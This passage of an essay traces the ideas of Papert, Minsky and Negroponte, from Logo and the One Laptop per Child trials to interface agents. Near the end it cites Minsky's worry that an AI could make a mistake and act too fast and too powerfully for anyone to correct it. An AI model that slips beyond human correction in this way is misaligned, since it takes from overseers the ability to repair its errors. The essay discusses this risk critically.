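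Mitchel Resnick, another member of Papert's group, carried this work furthest. He first extended Logo so that a child could program thousands of creatures on the screen at once and watch them behave like a colony of insects. The Lab's researchers also put a small computer inside the LEGO brick, so that a machine no longer needed a cable. In 1998 LEGO began selling a kit based on the idea, called Mindstorms after Papert's book. Resnick's group released Scratch in 2007. Children program in it by snapping colored blocks together on the screen, and they can publish their programs online for others to take apart and change. Millions of children have used it, which shows that Papert was right about how much they would enjoy programming. Researchers had begun in the early 1980s to study the separate question of whether programming makes children better thinkers.

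### Does Logo teach planning?

By 1983, between 200,000 and 250,000 children were using Logo, according to the company that sold it. Many teachers believed that it taught children to think. Roy Pea and Midian Kurland, psychologists at Bank Street College in New York, tested this belief in two studies, which they describe in *Logo Programming and the Development of Planning Skills* (1984). They chose planning because programmers do a lot of it, and they hoped to find that the skill carried over to other tasks.

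In the first study they tested 32 pupils at a private school in Manhattan, half of whom were learning Logo. The Logo pupils spent about thirty hours programming over the year, mostly on their own projects, as Papert recommended. Each child in the study looked at a map of a classroom and tried to plan the shortest route for doing six chores, such as watering the plants and feeding the hamster. Older children planned better than younger ones, and everyone improved with practice, but the Logo pupils did not do significantly better than the others.

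That result alone would not settle much. Each group had only eight children, and the younger Logo pupils scored higher on average (86 against 67 on their last plan), though the difference was not significant. They had also been ahead in the first test, which came after two months of Logo, so nobody can tell whether Logo gave them their lead or they had it from the start.

Pea and Kurland's second study was better. They tested 64 pupils at the end of the following year, after the teachers had begun giving more direct lessons in Logo. This time the children planned the chores by giving commands to an imaginary robot on a computer, a task so close to programming that any benefit should have been easy to see. On the third try, the Logo pupils' plans took about 1,160 seconds on average and the other pupils' about 1,135, while the best possible plan took 900. The Logo pupils also did not check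 their plans more often than the others, although children who had learned to debug might be expected to.

Pea and Kurland thought it very plausible that programming can improve thinking if teachers explain how to apply its lessons elsewhere, but they doubted that programming alone does so. Pea therefore advised teachers to rely less on discovery and more on explicit instruction, according to Daily Papert's *Debate Grows on LOGO’s Effect on Thinking Skills*.

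In *Computer Criticism vs. Technocentric Thinking* (1987), Papert scathingly accused his critics of treating Logo like a drug that either works or does not. Nobody asks whether wood produces good houses, he said, because everyone knows it depends on the carpenter. He argued that what children get from Logo likewise depends on their teachers, their friends and what they are trying to make. He also thought that an experiment which adds computers but keeps the rest of the school the same is bound to miss the point, because a computer does little if nothing else changes.

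Papert's argument has some merit. He had already written in *Mindstorms* that the mere presence of a computer would not be enough, and thirty hours in a year is far less than the children at Hennigan had. His other argument was weaker. He asked who had ever supposed that Logo would improve planning, and pointed out that many children program more like painters, who put down a red blob and decide later that it is the fire under a space shuttle. But Papert had supposed it himself, since *Mindstorms* lists planning a project among the powerful ideas that children meet through the turtle.

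Papert also cited controlled experiments when he liked the results. He praised one by Douglas Clements and Dominic Gullo at Kent State University, who found that children who learned Logo improved on several tests of thinking compared with children who used drill software. He noted that they had given a wide range of tests and so had a better chance of finding something. That is true, but it is also a reason to be careful with their findings. If the benefits depend on the whole culture of a school, supporters have to say what kind of culture is needed, or no failure can count as evidence against their claims.

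### One Laptop per Child

Negroponte began a much larger test of Papert's ideas in 2005, when he launched One Laptop per Child, a nonprofit that designed a cheap, sturdy laptop called the XO and persuaded governments to buy it for schoolchildren. He and Papert had wanted to bring computers to poorer countries since their time at the World Center in Paris. The program eventually reached about forty countries, and Peru's government allowed researchers to evaluate it through a randomized trial in which some rural primary schools received laptops before others.

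Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues reported the early results in *Technology and child development*, using data collected from 318 schools after fifteen months. The schools in the program had gone from about one computer for every eight pupils to slightly more than one per pupil, and children used computers much more in class and at home. Their scores in math and language did not improve. The researchers found some signs of better general reasoning but called them inconclusive.

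Supporters could still hope that the benefits would take longer to appear. Papert had said that no test given to him at age two would have revealed what gears were doing for him. In *Laptops in the Long Run* (2025), Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues looked for delayed effects in 531 schools over ten years. They found no significant effect on test scores, on finishing primary or secondary school, or on going to university.

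The sample was large enough to make this convincing. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the results rule out an average gain of more than 0.05 standard deviations in the second-grade exams, which would move a child from the middle of the class to about the 52nd percentile. The share of pupils who moved up to the next grade fell by one percentage point. Some of the comparison schools received laptops later, which could have hidden a benefit, but the results were the same for the early years, when the gap in access was widest. An earlier draft, *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024), reported significant harm to school completion, but the published version does not, so it would be wrong to say that the laptops made children drop out.

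One could defend the program as Papert had defended Logo, by arguing that the trial shows the results of using the laptops badly. The follow-up gives this some support. Teachers were supposed to get forty hours of training, but the program did not improve their computer skills, and the laptops added only a little to computer use in class. The program had little in common with Hennigan, where researchers worked beside the teachers and children spent months on a single project. The trial therefore cannot show that Papert's kind of school would fail in Peru.

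The laptop program's results count against the more ambitious claim in *Mindstorms*, that children with their own computers would learn much of the school curriculum without organized teaching. The program raised the share of children using an XO at home by 20 percentage points and made them better at using it, but did not improve their reasoning, vocabulary or internet skills. *One Laptop per Child at Home* (Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues, 2015) reports a separate trial in Lima that gave about a thousand children laptops to use at home. These children also became much better at using the laptops, but their teachers said they put less effort into schoolwork.

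Minsky had suggested a possible reason for this on a 2004 panel with Papert, which Kestenbaum and colleagues published. He said that the most important thing in learning is to copy how other people think, and he doubted that learning by doing achieves this. He wanted every child to spend a few hours a month with an adult worth copying. Harel's pupils had such adults around them every day, unlike a child alone with an XO. Cueto and colleagues note that when technology has raised test scores in developing countries, it has often been part of a structured program with extra hours and guided lessons. Pea had recommended something similar to Logo teachers in 1983.

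## Where Negroponte agreed and disagreed with Minsky and Papert

Brand thought that Papert, Minsky, Negroponte and Alan Kay all believed in studying and repairing errors, and that this belief underlay the whole Lab. Papert wrote about it most fully, in his account of debugging, but Negroponte's favorite story from the Hennigan School also illustrates it. A six-year-old labeled "learning-disabled" put a motor on a clump of LEGO bricks, and the clump shook so much that it wandered around the table. He added an off-center propeller, which made the shaking worse. Then he noticed that the clump jerked to the right when the motor started and to the left when it reversed. He put two light sensors underneath, drew a black line on the table and wrote a program that made the shaking clump follow the line by setting the propeller's direction according to which sensor detected it.

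Papert and Minsky treated mistakes differently. Papert cared mainly about what the programmer learns from a mistake, so he wanted the child to find the cause and correct it. Minsky cared about whether the program keeps running. He told students at the Lab to leave a bug alone and write another piece of code that detects when the bug is about to happen and prevents it, which he called "sloppy corrective programming". He said that an ordinary program may stop working when someone changes one line, but a dog with a hurt foot hops on the other three.

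Negroponte had learned to value criticism from defending his models in architecture school. He told InfiniteMIT that public criticism there reduced many people to tears but was a good way to learn, because the student is defending a thing that "isn't really you but is you". He also called himself "a constructionist at five-years-old" because he was always building things, though he was applying Papert's word in hindsight.

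### How a machine comes to know things

Negroponte disagreed with the other two most clearly about machine learning. Minsky and Papert wanted researchers to work on descriptions first and learning second. Minsky had made a related argument in 1968, which Negroponte quotes in *Soft Architecture Machines*. Minsky said that a machine could be intelligent without having learned to be, and that for the time being it would be more productive to study how people understand what they are told than to study only what they discover for themselves. This was a sensible place to start, since people learn much of what they know by being told.

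In the preface, Negroponte says he listened carefully to Minsky and Papert but came to "seriously wonder about their emphasis on problem solving, symbol manipulation, and descriptive systems". He also listened to Warren Brodey, who had proposed intelligent buildings in 1967, and Brodey's former partner Avery Johnson. He shared their interest in "soft robots" but saw no sign that they were making progress. He admits that he had not resolved the conflict between these two influences.

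A passage called "Two Approaches" contrasts putting knowledge into a machine directly, as Minsky did, with trying to give it the ability to learn, including the desire to learn. Negroponte illustrated the difference with two problems. The first is the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign the digits, and a programmer can supply rules for trying the likely ones first. The second is how a person appreciates a joke, which depends on the time, the culture and a shared history that may go back a few moments or a lifetime. He argued that nobody could build this knowledge in beforehand, because it keeps changing and its meaning depends on the person.

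Negroponte acknowledged that the descriptive method brings quick results and suits games and mathematical proofs, where everyone can tell whether the machine has succeeded. But he thought it loses context by cutting the world into manageable pieces. He asked of his own group's experiments whether a machine that can recognize a pile of cubes is any closer to recognizing a Swiss chalet in a pasture. The same question applies to the AI Lab's work with toy blocks.

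Negroponte also suggested that a machine might need fewer descriptions than Minsky and Papert supposed, because it could use part of the world as a model of itself. His group's sketch-recognition program stored the positions of the lines a person drew. In another experiment, a camera viewed the drawing from over the person's shoulder. The camera system could check the drawing again whenever it needed information, instead of depending on what a programmer had chosen to store.

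The book ends with a story in the same spirit, which Negroponte thought he had first heard from Papert. To find the shortest route between two cities, people first had a computer try every route, then had a person and a computer search together, and then gave the computer rules of thumb. In the last solution, someone without a computer uses a curtain ring for each city and ties the rings together with strings whose lengths match the roads. When the person pulls the rings for the two cities apart, the strings along the shortest route go taut first. If the story did come from Papert, he was less attached to symbols than he appears in the preface.

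Negroponte admitted that his own side's research on learning through dialogue had "produced very few results" and that the problem was so elusive that it led to "philosophical despair". In 1972, the evidence favored Minsky and Papert, because Winston's program had learned what an arch was and SEEK hadn't learned anything about gerbils.

By the mid-1980s, Papert described knowledge in terms much closer to Negroponte's. He told Brand about a 1959 conference in Ghana where the Nigerian delegation walked out. A delegate explained to him that when two Americans talk, each says what he thinks, and one of them has to turn out wrong. The delegate's own people would sit under a tree and talk, perhaps until the next day, and nobody would take a position until they all agreed on one. Papert said this had a huge influence on him, and he wanted children to learn mathematics through a similar kind of negotiation.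 He meant negotiation between people, whereas Negroponte had hoped that an architect and a machine would reach new ideas by arguing with each other.

Today's conversational AI has settled part of this dispute. Developers train a network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then adjust it using feedback on its answers, without writing descriptions of arches or jokes for it. This shows that Minsky and Papert were wrong to think researchers had to solve representation before learning. Researchers still understand only partly how the networks represent things. According to Brand, Minsky challenged developers to show him a machine that could tell a cat from a dog, and told his students that when someone did, they would have to rethink everything they thought they knew. Trained networks could reliably tell cats from dogs by the early 2010s.

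Negroponte was right that learning would matter more than built-in descriptions, but he was largely wrong about what a machine could learn from. He thought researchers had failed at automatic translation partly because they kept looking for meaning in the language itself. He borrowed a scale from Johnson that runs from telegrams, where words carry all the meaning, to lovemaking, where they are almost useless, and he complained that computer scientists stayed near the telegram end. Today's systems learned most of what they know from text written by strangers, and they can explain a joke without having a body or having known the person who told it for years.

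Their success does not show that text is enough for the kind of machine partner Negroponte wanted. When he came home and asked his wife to put the "whatchamacallit youknowwhere", she knew what he meant from his face, the weather and whether they were going out to dinner. A conversational system can use a record of what its user has told it, but that gives it much less context than she had from being there. It is still an open question whether a machine could pass Negroponte's acid test without living alongside him in some way.

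### What counts as progress

The Lab's rule was "demo or die", and Negroponte told Brand that its researchers did not write about anything until they had done it. Minsky wanted more than a working demonstration. He was trying to help Negroponte choose projects where a new theory could grow, instead of ones that only helped people a little in their craft. He said that millions of smart people were already doing the easy things with computers, so the Lab would have to be "better than a toy company", which is hard "because the toy companies are so good". He wanted people who did not care what happened in the outside world for five years, but he was not sure he could still attract them, because good programmers soon found out that they were worth a hundred thousand dollars making products.

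This was an awkward thing to want in a building full of sponsors, who came to see something work, but Negroponte partly agreed with him. When an idea was close to becoming a product, he usually turned down sponsors who wanted the Lab to take it one step further. Years earlier, in *Soft Architecture Machines*, he had admitted to "nagging doubts about what constitutes a good experiment". He wrote that his group kept making better operating systems and fancier graphics while avoiding the main questions about intelligence.

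Negroponte and Minsky differed over what a demonstration is worth by itself. Negroponte could fairly count Put That There as a result, but it did not explain how a machine could follow talk about things that are not on the screen. Minsky wanted a theory to answer that kind of question. His Society of Mind has the opposite weakness, since nobody has built much of it.

Papert's account of the New Math suggests that he would have found both demonstration and theory insufficient, though he did not address the choice between them directly. In the 1960s, schools in many countries began to build mathematics teaching on set theory, because mathematicians considered it fundamental. The mathematics was sound, but parents could no longer help with homework, and the program failed. Papert told Brand that people in conference rooms had planned the curriculum and imposed it from above, and that it had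 no roots in schools or the wider culture. Logo had instead spread through enthusiastic teachers, whose experience fed back into later versions. By this standard, One Laptop per Child made a poor start, since governments handed the laptops down to schools.

### Who directs whom

Papert thought that children love computers because they want to control an important part of the adult world, just as a small child grabs a pencil and scribbles with it. He therefore wanted the child to give the orders. Negroponte held a similar view in the early 1970s. He wrote in *Soft Architecture Machines* that he could be the best architect for his own needs. He wanted an understanding friend, preferably one who would share the risks, rather than a "paternalistic human or mechanical architect" to make his decisions.

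Papert and Negroponte were both trying to free people from experts, but Papert wanted a computer that does exactly what it is told, while Negroponte wanted one that fills in what the user left out. Negroponte said in 2019 that participatory architecture had occupied his group for only a couple of years, and that its long-term interest was making computers easier to use. This aim can conflict with Papert's, because a program that corrects a child's mistake also removes the chance to learn from it.

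By 1995, Negroponte expected people to give computers whole errands. In a passage from his bestseller *Being Digital*, reproduced in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he predicted that people would send out interface agents to collect information for them, as a sheriff sends out a posse, and that these agents would send out agents of their own. He contrasted this with exploring the web oneself, which he expected people to go on doing. Unlike the two equal associates of 1970, these agents are subordinates, who may be wanted for their judgment but are not expected to argue about the goal.

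Negroponte's interface agents also had little in common with Minsky's agents. Each of Minsky's agents does one small job and understands nothing, whereas an interface agent has to know what a person wants and judge what is worth bringing back. Minsky would have called something like this an agency rather than an agent. He told visiting Apple executives that the part of the brain that walks does not want to know whether its owner is going home or to work. An interface agent does need to know this, because someone on the way to a meeting wants different news from someone on the way to bed.

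The best-known critic of interface agents was Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. He coined the term "direct manipulation" for software in which users act on visible objects and see the results at once. In *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents* (1997), a published debate with Pattie Maes of the Media Lab, he argued that people want to feel they did the job themselves. He also argued that an agent that adapts to its user is hard to predict, and that when it makes a mistake, it is unclear who is responsible. He preferred displays that let people search quickly for themselves, such as a chart of films that the user narrows down with sliders.

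Maes replied that computers now held too much information, changing too fast, for people to manage it all by hand, and that many users were untrained. She wanted agents to work alongside direct manipulation rather than replace it, and users to be able to understand what an agent was doing and stay in control. She had already tried to build in this kind of control with an e-mail agent, described in *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994). The agent monitored how its user handled messages, compared each new message with earlier ones and calculated a confidence level for its prediction of what the user would do. The user set two confidence thresholds, and the agent made a suggestion above the lower one and acted by itself above the higher one.

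This is a good answer to the complaint about control, although a confident agent can still be wrong. It does not answer the objection that follows from Papert's work, which is that someone who accepts an agent's suggestions may get through the mail faster but will not learn much about how the agent sorts it. This is a serious problem for a child learning geometry, though it hardly matters for e-mail.

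### What could go wrong

Papert seems to have left no forecast about machines that surpass people. He worried about a nearer danger, that schools would use computers to program children. Negroponte worried about the home. He wrote in *Soft Architecture Machines* that intelligent surroundings "totter between being unimaginably oppressive and unbelievably exciting", and his group was building something that might make them oppressive, a doorway called GREET with 280 photocells. Its designer, Mark Lavin, meant it to recognize people by their height, weight, stride, foot size and profile. They weren't supposed to have to speak or touch the doorknob, since then they might as well carry a key. Negroponte saw that such doors could "raise havoc with our privacies".

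Negroponte also imagined a dishwasher that accidentally turned on the television, whose light then made the windows open and the shades close. At the other extreme was a "genius-house" that bullied and belittled the people in it. He did not think designers could just aim halfway between the two, because the right balance would differ between families. His remedy for the stupid house was a house that understood its occupants, but such a house would have to watch them more closely, which makes the privacy problem worse. In 2019, he was still describing a doorknob that recognizes its owner, and he pointed out that it need not fetch the owner's picture from a central server. Avoiding the server would make it harder for a company to collect everyone's faces, but would not stop the house from nagging.

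In the 1980s he depended on a digital wristwatch that held his telephone, telex and credit card numbers. He could not replace it because no other watch could take over the data. "I am the prisoner of this watch," he told Brand. A few days later the battery ran down and he lost everything stored in it.

Minsky's fears were on a larger scale. When Brand asked him when machines would match and surpass human intelligence, Minsky said in 100 to 300 years. Machines already do so much of what people then considered intelligent that even 100 years now looks far too long. Minsky probably did not think the problem itself required that long, since he later blamed the slow progress on other researchers' choice of methods.

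He was more worried about what would happen next. Evolution guided by intelligence could do in a few hundred years what would take ordinary evolution trillions, leaving "no time to iron out the bugs". He joked that a machine might fill the universe with styrofoam because it had a wrong theory that the cosmos needs a shock absorber. The danger he described is serious, because a machine could make a mistake without any malice and be too powerful and too fast for anyone to correct it. Debugging, which all three men admired, works only if somebody can still make the repair.

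Minsky was much more cheerful in his 1994 *Scientific American* essay, *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* He argued that people could escape the limits of their bodies and brains by replacing the parts, and that their artificial descendants might think a million times faster than humans. He answered the title's question with yes, "but they will be our children". He was dismayed that most of the people he asked thought human lives were already long enough. He did not answer his own worry about the styrofoam in the essay, and the speed he looked forward to would make it worse. Parents have years to correct a child's wrong theories, but a machine running at a million times human speed would get through thirty years of thinking in about a quarter of an hour.
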